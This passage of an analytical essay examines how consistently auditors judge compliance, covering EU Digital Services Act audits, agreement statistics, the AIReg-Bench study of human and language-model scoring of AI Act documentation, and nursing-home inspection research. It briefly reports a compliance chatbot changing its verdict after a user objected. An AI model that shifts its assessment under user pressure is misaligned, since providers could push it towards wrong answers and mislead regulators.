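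EY's caution has some basis. FTI also concluded that X gave researchers the access to public data that the Act requires, although the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, cites this as a reason to doubt the audits' rigor. Still, readers could at least challenge FTI's conclusion, which they can't do when an auditor gives none.

Some auditors limit their work more broadly. In its report on YouTube, EY offered no "form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. Yet EY reached favourable conclusions about YouTube's recommender systems after checking, for example, whether the parameters in the code matched the public description.

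EY inspected YouTube's risk-scoring criteria, its thresholds and its reasons for each rating. Holznagel found no sign that EY had assessed the risks itself. An auditor who works this way could pass a platform that followed its own procedure carefully but overlooked its most serious risk.

The Commission's audit rules encourage this approach. They require auditors to analyse whether a platform's measures are effective, but most of the detail concerns how the platform made its assessment. They require tests of the algorithms only if the auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance, and an auditor who relies on the platform's documents may never develop such doubts.

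### Two rounds of results

Most overall opinions in the first round of Digital Services Act audits were negative, although one might expect audits that satisfy only the wording to produce mostly favourable ones. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts negative overall reports for 18 of the 19 services, all except Wikipedia. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives 84%, which would be 16 services. The difference may come from how mixed opinions were classified.

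Much of this follows from the rule that one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Only 11% of the first-round opinions on individual duties were negative. By Zornetta's count, Booking.com failed 17 duties and Google Play failed one, but both are in Compact's negative group. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how strict an audit was or how well a service performed.

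Auditors could be severe when they had something definite to compare, as in two findings that did not require them to decide what the Act means by "effective". Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the retailer's internal data and got different numbers from those in its published transparency report. FTI found that X's transparency report left out the error rates of its automated moderation.

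The second round came out in late 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 19 negative overall opinions among 23 services. KPMG compares the opinions on individual duties:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative, recommender systems (Articles 27 and 38) | 13% to 25%, depending on the duty | 0% |
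| Negative, telling people what happened to content they reported (Article 16(5)) | 15% | 43% |

KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, describes the overall trend as steady improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the platforms had another year to write procedures and fix faults. But the positive, mixed and negative shares add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on the main risk duties for about one service in six. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

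The set of services also changed when four joined for the first time. Wikipedia had no negative findings in the first round, but in the second it had a higher share of them than any other service. Either Wikipedia had become much worse at complying or its auditor had applied the Act more strictly, and the percentages don't show which.

Auditors passed platforms on recommender systems while commenting that many, according to KPMG, still give too little detail about how they weight the parameters. This makes the result, which looks like the greatest success, less impressive, because Article 27 requires platforms to explain the parameters' relative importance, and that is a central part of the duty.

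Results were less positive for Article 35, the broadest duty, which concerns reducing risk. Auditors gave 30% of services a positive opinion, 43% a positive opinion with comments and 9% a negative opinion, and reached no conclusion on 17%. KPMG attributes the many comments on the risk duties partly to the duties' broad and subjective wording.

Companies published a third round of risk reports in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a searchable library of the reports, which should make it easier to check whether auditors interpret the same duty the same way from year to year.

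### Whether auditors should interpret the law

EY agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report makes Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The case for this arrangement is that interpreting the law is a task for regulators and courts. An accounting firm has no authority to decide what "frequently" means, and if every firm decided for itself, one could fail a platform for conduct that another would pass.

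The Commission's audit rules give this position some support, because auditors must base their criteria on information that includes the platform's own benchmarks. The profession had also asked for more clarity while the rules were in draft. Zornetta goes further and argues that, without shared benchmarks, auditors can't realistically give the reasonable assurance that the regime requires. Compact expects official guidance, completed investigations and court rulings to clarify the unclear terms.

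Holznagel argues that Article 37 requires the auditor to assess compliance with the Act itself, rather than with the platform's reading of it. He thinks the rules mention the platform's benchmarks so that both sides can use compatible metrics, and that the auditor must still decide what the duty means. He accepts that this would make audits more subjective and that auditors might disagree, as lower courts sometimes do, but he thinks several independent readings would help to settle the law.

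FTI showed that an auditor can judge whether terms and conditions are clear without claiming a court's authority. It applied specific readability tests to X's terms and conditions and disclosed the benchmark, so someone who disagreed could have proposed another test or pass mark.

The auditors are right that they can't settle the law, and a platform that passes an audit may still be in breach. But they can't avoid interpretation by leaving it to the platform. If an auditor accepts the platform's view that 72 hours is "timely", the audit relies on an interpretation chosen by a company that benefits from a lenient one.

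Waiting for the regulator would also take a long time. By January 2026, KPMG had counted 15 investigations that followed the Commission's requests for information, and only three had ended. The Commission does interpret the open terms in such cases. For example, its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* applies the words "reasonable, proportionate and effective" to an online marketplace's measures against illegal products. That interpretation helps the auditor of another marketplace more than the auditor of a video app.

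Chapman proposes that regulators, platforms and civil society agree on the most important definitions and on minimum standards of evidence. A word like "timely" could be defined as a number of hours, but "effective" is harder to define this way because a shop and a social network have different risks. Solarova and colleagues warn that too much standardisation could make audits rigid.

Until such definitions exist, an auditor could report the result under the platform's definition and under a stricter one. For Meta's advertising rule, EY could have confirmed that users with a stated age under 18 saw no advertisements, and then estimated how many other users were probably children. The Commission could then have decided which figure matters under the law, so EY would not have had to give a legal opinion.

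## How far auditors agree with one another

Each platform in the Digital Services Act audits had one auditor a year, so readers couldn't tell whether a second auditor would have reached the same conclusions. Customers who rely on an ordinary certificate have the same problem. Researchers measure agreement by giving several assessors the same case. Most of these studies concern hospitals and restaurants, but one uses documents about invented AI systems.

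### Agreement and correctness

Auditors' verdicts are reliable if they agree and valid if they are correct. Ten auditors who all test the ambulance software on clear recordings may agree that it passes and all be wrong about how it handles real calls, so high agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. Low agreement is stronger evidence of a problem, because when one auditor passes a system and another fails it against the same requirement, they can't both be right.

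*Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures* measured how often pharmacy inspectors in Uganda agreed with one another and with a "gold standard" inspector. The inspectors assessed pharmacies at eight public health facilities on 67 measures. On the median measure, they agreed with one another 71% of the time and with the gold standard 69% of the time.

The verdicts varied more. Inspectors from the central office matched the gold standard at all eight facilities, but district inspectors matched it at only three. They certified four facilities that should have failed and refused the only one that should have passed. At each of the four wrongly certified facilities, the district inspector differed from the gold standard on a single critical measure, so auditors can agree on nearly every item and still reach opposite verdicts.

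Eight facilities are too few to support much of a general conclusion about Ugandan inspectors. The central inspectors' perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because failing all eight facilities without visiting them would have given the right result for seven.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two auditors give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but misleading when most verdicts are "pass". If five of 100 items should fail, an auditor who passes all 100 without checking them will agree with one who judges every item correctly on 95% of them.

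Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two auditors would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In both cases in the table, two auditors agree on 90 of 100 items, and each is stricter in half of their disagreements.

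| | Most items pass | Half the items pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first case, each auditor passes 90% of the items. By chance, both would pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The low figure reflects a real weakness, since the auditors agreed on only five of the 15 items that at least one of them failed.

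Kappa values from different fields are hard to compare, because the same two auditors, working equally carefully, would get a lower kappa in a field where nearly everyone complies than in one with many failures.

Cohen's kappa is for two assessors, but Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number, even if some of them did not assess every case. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a five-point scale, it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a much larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

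### Different evidence, readings and strictness

Auditors can disagree because they have seen different evidence, read a requirement differently, or are not equally strict. The software company described earlier had six unapproved releases among 60. If two auditors each inspect 12 releases at random, there is a 37% chance that only one of them will find an unapproved release. Both will have done their work properly, and only larger samples would bring their results closer together.

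Two auditors who find the same unapproved change may disagree about whether it was a release or a routine change of settings, which the procedure doesn't cover. A definition of "release" would help them agree, but more evidence wouldn't. Even if they agree that it was a release, one may grade the lapse as minor and the other as major. A certification body can reduce such differences by having its auditors grade the same cases and compare their results.

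When one auditor is stricter than another, their judgments usually differ in the same direction across many cases, whereas differences in how they interpret the standard tend to vary from clause to clause. The two can be hard to tell apart, because an auditor who reads every vague word in its most demanding sense will look strict.

### AIReg-Bench

The most direct evidence on the AI Act comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). Hardly any real technical documentation is public, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts, each describing how an invented AI system dealt with one article of the Act. The excerpts covered Articles 9 (risk management), 10 (data), 12 (record-keeping), 14 (human oversight) and 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). They described systems for eight high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch.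 The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a subtle violation.

Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student assessed the excerpts. All six listed regulation as a specialty, but only two listed AI regulation. They attended a training session and spent about 20 minutes on each excerpt. They could look things up but could not use language models. Three of them independently scored each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how plausible the documents were, with a median of 4 out of 5.

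Krippendorff's alpha for the compliance scores was 0.651, just below the minimum for tentative conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two assessors with opposite leanings. On a five-point scale, one leaned about 0.9 points towards low scores and the other 0.6 points towards high ones. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. However, removing the most extreme assessors raises agreement in almost any group, and Marino and colleagues kept them in for their main results. A certification body couldn't identify the outliers among its auditors in advance unless it had tested them on the same cases.

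The assessors disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15. These contain the phrases "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate" accuracy, so the result fits the idea that outcome clauses divide auditors. The widest split on a single excerpt concerned Article 9, where two assessors rated compliance 5 (very likely) and the third rated it 1 (very unlikely).

A published example shows how a more typical disagreement arises. It describes software that predicts traffic hazards and was trained mostly on data from wealthy city centres. Outlying districts had about 35% of the area's roads but supplied less than 12% of the accident reports, and the software underestimated the risk there. The provider had adjusted the model but could not fully correct the problem, and put a warning in the instructions.

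All three assessors noticed the gap in the data, and they gave scores of 2, 3 and 3. The one who gave a 2 found the provider's justifications unreasonable but did not give a 1, because Article 10 has few clear-cut requirements and the minimum was hard to identify. Another wanted to know what effect the adjustments had. The third thought a warning to users was not enough. They had the same evidence and similar criticisms, but none of them could identify a specific limit in the Act that the provider had breached.

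These scores are close, but an auditor has to pass or fail the system. All three would have failed it if a pass required a 4, but two would have passed it if a pass required a 3. An alpha calculated on a five-point scale can therefore differ from the agreement on final verdicts.

### What the excerpts leave out

The assessors in the study all received the same excerpt and could not test the system, inspect its logs or question its developers. The study therefore measures only differences in interpretation and strictness. Real auditors would also collect different evidence, which should lower agreement.

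The excerpts were also unusually complete and truthful, because the researchers told the language model not to create violations by leaving out details or lying. No one therefore had to spot omissions that one auditor might catch and another miss, such as a provider's failure to mention a biased dataset.

The mix of good and bad systems probably raised alpha as well. The scores covered the whole scale, with 56 ones and 111 fives among the 360. If most real applicants fix their obvious faults before an audit, the cases will be more alike, and equally good assessors will get a lower alpha.

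Other features of real audits should raise agreement. Auditors often work in teams, can ask for clarification, and will eventually have harmonised standards. The assessors worked from the articles alone in 2025, when there were no such standards or court rulings. An alpha of 0.651 is a reasonable first estimate of how far lawyers agree about the Act's wording, but accredited auditors could agree more or less than that.

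### Hospital inspectors in England

A larger study tested working inspectors on equally broad requirements. In 2014, England's Care Quality Commission was trying out a new system in which teams used expert judgment instead of a detailed checklist to decide whether hospitals were safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) gave 286 of these inspectors the same ten short extracts from inspection reports. The inspectors chose which of the five headings each extract belonged under and rated it outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate.

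Boyd and colleagues then simulated groups of five that decided by majority vote. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Decision | Individual inspectors | Simulated groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Which heading the evidence belongs under | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Which rating it deserves | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Inspectors agreed much more on how good the care was than on which requirement a problem fell under. For example, a lack of interpreters could count as a failure to provide safe care or a failure to respond to patients' needs. AI auditors could have the same difficulty. If a hiring tool performs poorly for applicants over 55, one auditor might record a fault in the data, another a fault in accuracy and a third a fault in risk management. The provider could then receive quite different instructions about what to fix.

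The overall alpha for ratings also doesn't show how closely inspectors were split on some extracts. On one extract, 93% of inspectors chose "good". On another, 51% chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good", so two inspectors picked at random would disagree about half the time. Taking a majority vote hardly helps here, because the votes of two groups of five would also differ about half the time.

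As in AIReg-Bench, some inspectors tended to rate high or low across several extracts. Professional background explained little, and more experience increased agreement on some extracts but reduced it on others. The interviews suggest that inspectors' uncertainty about what the categories meant better explains the differences. Some defined an "outstanding" service as one they would travel 100 miles to use.

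Inspectors also disagreed about whether to give credit for improvement. In one discussion, an inspector objected to rating a department good when it had had three "never events", serious errors that proper precautions should prevent, in six months. A colleague replied that its new precautions were the best he had ever seen. The Commission's policy was to rate current quality, but some inspectors thought this counterproductive and gave credit for improvement anyway. An AI auditor would face the same choice if a provider had just replaced a badly biased model.

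The groups in the study only voted, whereas real inspection teams discuss the evidence. Discussion may help a mistaken member change their mind, or may let a confident member persuade the others. Boyd and colleagues observed useful challenges in some meetings, but in others they observed too little time for discussion or views that grew further apart.

### Auditors and inspectors at work

Differences between auditors can begin with their instructions, before they judge a case. Sepeng, Lourens and colleagues (2024), in *Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines*, interviewed managers at three South African certification bodies about the international guidance on auditing management systems. The bodies read some clauses differently and wrote different instructions for their auditors. Many of these auditors were freelancers who worked for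 several bodies and had to switch between sets of instructions. The managers also described auditors who applied requirements of their own that weren't in the standard.

Sepeng and colleagues identified ten accredited bodies, but only three took part, and the study did not compare their verdicts. It shows that accreditation allows differences between bodies, even though all three were subject to the same rules for certifiers.

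Auditors from the same certification body can also work differently. For *Exploring hospital certification processes from the certification body's perspective*, Johannesen and Wiig (2020) spent 59 hours watching three lead auditors assess Norwegian hospitals against ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. None of them had a prepared list of questions. One took detailed notes throughout, while another preferred open discussion and wrote down only a few words. One estimated that checking made up about 30% of her work, and she spent much of the rest encouraging improvement.

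All three auditors usually interviewed staff in groups, often with a manager present. This can help people remember how a process works, but an employee may be less willing to admit that nobody follows it. The auditors visited different organisations, so the study can't show whether their styles would have led to different verdicts.

For *Quality management system auditing*, Kuceja (2017) observed five ISO 9001 audits of small companies. The auditors arrived with a detailed idea of what they expected to find, whatever the company did, and took little interest in how its processes worked. Auditors who share such expectations might agree very often and overlook the same faults. Kuceja concludes that a certificate does not guarantee conformity with the standard, though five audits are too few to show how often this happens.

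Statistical studies of inspections cover far more cases. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined audits of whether factories followed their customers' codes of conduct. A 2021 summary of the study gives the scale as nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Teams with less training or experience reported fewer violations, as did all-male teams and teams that had visited the supplier before. (Who paid for the audit also mattered, which a later section covers.)

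The finding on training probably reflects differences in evidence, because an untrained auditor may see a problem without recognising it. A similar gap seems likely in AI audits, where an auditor who has never built a model may not think to ask whether test data leaked into the training data. The finding on repeat visits is harder to interpret, because a returning team may have become too friendly with the supplier or may know that the supplier has already fixed its worst problems.

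Even the order of an inspector's appointments can affect the result. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor compliance, and became more lenient as the day went on. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, they cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection, and 5.1% fewer in inspections that might prolong the shift.

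These effects are small for any one restaurant. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) gives an average of 2.4 violations per inspection. The expected number would fall by about 12%, or 0.3 of a violation, by the fifth inspection of the day. An AI audit usually takes days, so fatigue between appointments matters less, but an auditor who has just left a badly run company could still be stricter with the next one.

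Food inspectors often disagree when they assess the same restaurant. In a trial that began in 2014 in the county around Seattle, pairs of inspectors visited restaurants together and scored them separately. *Does Peer Review Work?* reports that they disagreed 60% of the time under identical conditions. According to Stanford University, they cited major health code items differently in 60% of inspections, even when they agreed on the food risks. Since an inspection covers many items, the rate of disagreement on any one item would be much lower.

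Ho, who helped design the trial, found that inspectors disagreed about how serious a risk was and how the code applied to particular circumstances. The county used the joint visits to identify which violations caused the most confusion and then trained its staff on them. Certification bodies could do the same by occasionally sending two auditors to the same client.

A health code is more concrete than most of the AI Act, so this result is discouraging for AI audits. But AI auditors can run the same test on the same version of a model and get nearly the same figures, whereas food inspectors may find a kitchen cleaner an hour later. When a criterion depends on such a test, AI auditors' evidence should differ less than food inspectors' does.

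### Software as an assessor

Marino and colleagues gave ten language models the same 120 excerpts and compared the models' scores with the median of the three human scores. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large gaps more heavily than small ones.

| Model (all from 2025 or earlier) | Weighted kappa | Scored higher than the human median | Scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
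| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 17% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 43% | 5% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 54% | 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models, was within one point of the human median on all but seven excerpts. Its agreement with that median (0.863) isn't directly comparable with the agreement among the assessors (0.651), because a median of three scores varies less than a single assessor's score. A fairer test compared the model with individual assessors on 60 excerpts. In 91% of comparisons, the model's score was at least as close to the other assessors' scores as the score of the assessor it would replace was.

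The models also differed in strictness. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, it lost most of its leniency, but its weighted kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722. It became stricter without getting better at identifying the excerpts that deserved low scores. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.45 to 0.92, so a provider's result could depend heavily on which model the assessor used.

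The models of late 2026 are far more capable and may well do better on the same excerpts. Newer benchmarks cover other tasks. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tests whether software assigns an AI system to the right risk category, and *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports on a question-answering challenge about the Act. A model could do well at either task and still misjudge whether a provider's data are "sufficiently representative".

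A high score on AIReg-Bench also means only that a model's judgments match those of six people who often disagreed with one another. If those people were too lenient about human oversight, a model that matched their judgments would also be too lenient.

Many companies will encounter a simpler form of automated assessment, the free online checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots and two analysed technical material. Most mainly determined a system's risk category. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which require most of the hard judgments.

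Some of the tools relied on different interpretations of the law. One treated any "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, while another had a question specifically about remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is closer to the Act. A shop that used live face recognition could therefore get opposite answers from the two.

Given the same description of a system, one chatbot classified the system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk, the correct answer, when it ran on GPT-5. In a compliance-checking conversation, the verdict also changed from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a provider could push for a wrong answer in the same way.

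Tao and colleagues also collected 48 reports by putting six invented cases through the eight questionnaires. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". Some of this caution is appropriate, because a tool has no access to facts that the user hasn't supplied. But if two reports both state that obligations "may apply", they agree only because neither reaches a conclusion. Tao and colleagues did not calculate how often the tools agreed or set out to establish the correct legal answer for every case.

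### Two teams at one organisation

A direct test of agreement would be to have two accredited teams audit the same AI system independently and compare their verdicts. No one seems to have published such a study, although certification bodies may have made these comparisons privately.

In the nearest equivalent, *Researching the reliability of accreditation survey teams* (Greenfield, Pawsey and colleagues, 2013), two teams assessed a large Australian teaching hospital for accreditation at the same time. Their ratings and recommendations agreed closely. But the assessors, who were under pressure, broke the agreed rules by discussing the evidence and the meaning of the standards with one another, which may explain some of the agreement. Late changes of personnel and a breakdown in working relationships also hampered the study.

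Even without these problems, one hospital would have been too few. If two teams disagreed about one organisation in five, a study of a single organisation would still find agreement 80% of the time. If they audited 30 AI systems and disagreed about six, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of disagreement would run from about 10% to 37%. That range is wide, but it would give buyers much more information than they have now.

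Such a study could also separate the causes of disagreement. After each team had reached a verdict, the researchers could give it the other team's evidence and ask it to decide again. If the verdicts then matched, the teams had probably disagreed because they had seen different evidence. If the verdicts still differed, each team could explain how it had read the requirement and where it had set the pass mark. Marino and colleagues cite an estimate of €7,500 for assessing one system under the Act, so assessing 30 systems a second time would cost about €225,000.

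## Whether longer checklists make verdicts more consistent

When auditors disagree about a broad requirement, drafters often split it into narrower ones. Two auditors may differ over whether the ambulance software is "valid", but they will almost certainly agree on whether its test report has a date. Supporters of longer checklists argue that auditors rate narrow items more consistently than broad ones, and that consistent ratings on the items produce a consistent verdict. On this view, drafters should keep splitting broad requirements until each item has an obvious answer.

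Test theory gives this argument some support. In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for how a test's reliability changes with its length. If the total score on a test has a reliability of r, a test k times as long has a reliability of:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, a ten-item checklist with a reliability of 0.60 would reach 0.86 if it were lengthened to 40 items of the same kind, because an assessor's random errors on different items partly cancel out. But the formula assumes that the assessor rates the new items as carefully as the old ones. An assessor who has one day for either list can spend only a quarter as long on each item of the longer one.

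Two auditors can also give similar total scores but report different faults. Suppose they agree on each item 98% of the time and their disagreements are independent. They would produce identical findings about half the time on a 31-item checklist, but only about one time in 25 on a 159-item checklist.

### Who asks for more items

Checklist inflation happens when drafters add items by splitting broad requirements into ever narrower ones. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) describes how it happened in the regulation of American nursing homes, where nearly everyone with influence wanted it.

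The push for tighter wording often began with a complaint from the industry. A home that had failed a broad standard would find that a similar home had passed, and would ask its trade association to get the wording tightened. Consumer groups also wanted tighter wording because they thought vague standards were impossible to enforce. Legislators and federal officials suspected that inspectors used the vagueness as an excuse not to act. Lawyers expected trouble in court, and scientists wanted every inspector to measure the same things in the same way.

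A broad standard would therefore become two narrower ones, and each of those might later become three. By 1986, there were more than 500 federal standards. Reforms that year cut them to 357, but a 1987 law added many more. Most states also had their own rules, so a typical inspector checked more than a thousand rules in total.

Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, suggest why this is hard to stop. After a scandal, a new rule gives politicians and campaigners a quick result to show their supporters. It costs the government almost nothing, because inspectors rarely get extra time to enforce it and instead check the older rules a little less carefully.

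### Thirty-one broad standards in Australia

Australia took a different course in 1987, after its own nursing-home scandals. Governments, nursing-home owners, unions, professionals and consumer groups negotiated 31 standards, which they described as outcomes. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a "homelike environment". Critics called the standards "motherhood statements". Braithwaite and Braithwaite agreed at the time and did not believe that inspectors could rate homes against such standards consistently.

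They and their colleagues tested this at 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three inspectors visited each home, and an independent rater, an experienced nurse, inspected it at the same time. The team and the rater could not discuss the standards during the visit. They rated each standard "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", and compared ratings only after both had decided.

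The raters gave the same rating for the "homelike environment" standard at 88% of the homes, and at 94% after discussing their reasons. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.77 to 0.89 for this standard. For the total score across all 31 standards, reliability was 0.93 before discussion and 0.96 afterwards.

The inspectors agreed about failures as often as about passes, and on 12 of the 31 standards fewer than half of the ratings were "met", so their agreement wasn't merely a result of most homes passing. When they disagreed, they had seen different evidence about as often as they had interpreted the standard differently.

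### Hundreds of narrow standards in the United States

American researchers had also sent two teams to the same homes. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare three of these studies:

| Study | Homes | Timing of the two inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin project | 20 | 30.5 days apart on average | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day apart | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
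| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | At the same time | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |

The American inspectors had more precise standards and more detailed instructions than the Australians, spent more hours in each home and, in Tennessee, worked in much larger teams. Yet they appeared to agree with each other far less than the Australians did. Braithwaite and Braithwaite call this the reliability paradox, in which efforts to make each part of an inspection more reliable can make the whole less reliable.

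### How inspectors coped with a thousand rules

Braithwaite and Braithwaite base their explanation on 103 inspections that their research team watched in the two countries. No American inspector could remember a thousand rules, so inspectors relied on a general sense of good care. When they noticed something that fell short of it, they searched for a rule number to record it under. One problem could produce one deficiency, three or none, depending on how hard they searched. One inspector estimated that colleagues used about 10% of their state's rules repeatedly and never used most of the others.

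Once a team had recorded the problems it had noticed, its leader ticked "met" for every remaining rule without reading it. If staff had wrongly tied a resident to a chair, the team might cite the rule on restraints but pass the home on the rules on freedom of movement and residents' choice. Most of the ratings were therefore not based on evidence.

The inspectors' professions also influenced what they found. Nurses tended to find nursing problems, and pharmacists tended to find problems with medicines. One team in Chicago passed a home on every dietary standard because its dietary problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. A dietician came two weeks later and failed the home on many of those standards.

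Long lists also gave inspectors more discretion, although legislators had expected the opposite. An inspector who wanted to be severe could cite a rule the home had broken the year before, making the new finding a repeat violation. A more sympathetic inspector could record the same problem under a rule with no real consequences.

Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss each one. They listed the positive and negative evidence on it and went back for more if they found a gap. They then had to explain every rating, including the passes, to the home's managers. American teams reported only the failures, so nobody asked them to justify a rating of "met".

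Detailed instructions about evidence caused similar problems. In a New York trial, inspectors had to use medical records to judge whether a resident's pressure sore was healing. One inspector watched staff treat the sore and found it was getting worse. The evaluators counted this as a departure from the protocol, because the inspector had done more than the instructions required. If every inspector had read only the records, they would have agreed more often and missed the poor care.

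Managers learned to satisfy such protocols too. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in people who were asleep.

### How much of the difference is real

The Australian and American percentages measure different things because the Australian one includes every standard that both sides rated "met", while the American ones count only deficiencies. The two auditors in the earlier kappa example agreed on 90% of items overall, but on only a third of the items that at least one of them marked as failed.

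A rough conversion makes the studies easier to compare. The average home in the Australian study met 18 of the 31 standards and failed 13. Suppose that blind agreement averaged 88% across all the standards, as it did for "homelike environment", and that every disagreement was about whether the home had met the standard. Then both sides would have recorded about 75% of the failures recorded by at least one side.

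In Tennessee, the second team found twice as many deficiencies as the first, so the two teams shared only about 9% of all the deficiencies either cited. Agreement between teams was therefore about 75% in Australia, compared with 8%, 9% and 58% in the American studies. The 58% study is the only American one in which both teams visited at the same time, as they did in Australia. It covered just 13 homes, so the 17-percentage-point gap between its result and Australia's is weak evidence by itself.

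Timing can't easily explain the two lowest figures, though. The Tennessee inspections were only a day apart. In the Wisconsin project, according to an internal government memorandum, most of the deficiencies found in the second inspection had already existed during the first. Homes also had time to correct faults before the second team arrived, yet that team found many more.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from classification, because two inspectors who see the same resident tied to a chair but cite different rules count as disagreeing. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept that this could be a statistical artefact, but they reply that having so many rules causes the inconsistency and that the home still suffers from it. Their reply is a good defence of their practical conclusion, but American inspectors may still have noticed the same problems more often than the figures indicate.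 The English hospital inspectors described earlier had only five headings and struggled to agree on where a problem belonged, so overlap between items matters as well as their number.

The Australian sample has weaknesses too. The raters could choose which homes filled the quotas for size and type. They had instructions to favour homes with problems, which should have made agreement harder. But there were only two independent raters, both unusually experienced, and the homes were all in two states. Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that inspectors from different states would agree much less.

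Training is another possible explanation. About 93% of Australia's directors of nursing, who ran the homes, had attended a course on the standards. When 410 of them rated their own homes, their ratings matched the inspectors' 92% of the time on average. People who had helped to negotiate the standards, or had studied them, may have shared an understanding that the wording alone would not have given them. The team and the independent rater recorded their ratings before discussing them, so discussion between them can't explain the 88%, though discussion within the team may well have helped.

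The Wisconsin project offers a comparison within one country. Its researchers developed a measure of care with only 11 criteria, and five two-person teams used it at nine homes with a reliability of 0.78. American assessors could therefore agree when they had a short list, but these assessors worked for researchers, and no home risked a penalty. At another 65 homes, scores on the measure correlated only 0.12 with the number of citations from government inspectors.

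Researchers in Britain shortened an inspection checklist for care homes by keeping only the items that had proved reliable, and its reliability rose from 0.38 to 0.67. This supports using fewer items, but not necessarily broader items, because the ones they kept could have been the narrowest.

These studies are good evidence that adding items doesn't automatically make inspections more consistent. None compared the same inspectors using a short list at some homes and a long one at others, so the studies can't show how much length itself matters.

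### Faults that a quick inspection misses

Australian inspectors may also have agreed partly because they all ended their inquiries at the same stage. One standard required homes to help residents control their own money. Inspectors asked a manager how the accounts worked, looked at some documents and asked residents and visitors about problems. Two teams that did this would usually agree. A third team that audited every resident's account might discover fraud, which would lower agreement but make the inspection more accurate.

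American inspectors systematically checked for mistakes as staff gave out drugs, and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors had no such check and consistently missed these errors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite recommend that Australia adopt some American methods, such as systematically observing treatments, so their argument for broad standards allows a few precise tests.

### What happened to the Australian system

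The founders of the Australian system had planned to interpret the standards more strictly as homes improved. By 1994, officials were treating the standards as minimums. A new government, elected in 1996, replaced government inspection with accreditation. The Australian Government's *Quality of Care Principles 1997* (1997) gave the new Accreditation Standards their legal basis.

The new checklist was still short, with 44 expected outcomes under four broad standards, according to *Residential aged care*, a page by the advocacy group Aged Care Crisis. But according to Braithwaite and colleagues, assessors now spent more time on documents, and managers now normally suggested which residents to interview. More than 99% of assessments of individual outcomes found that the home complied.

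With a pass rate that high, two assessors would agree by chance about 98% of the time, so their agreement would be almost no evidence that they had examined the homes properly.

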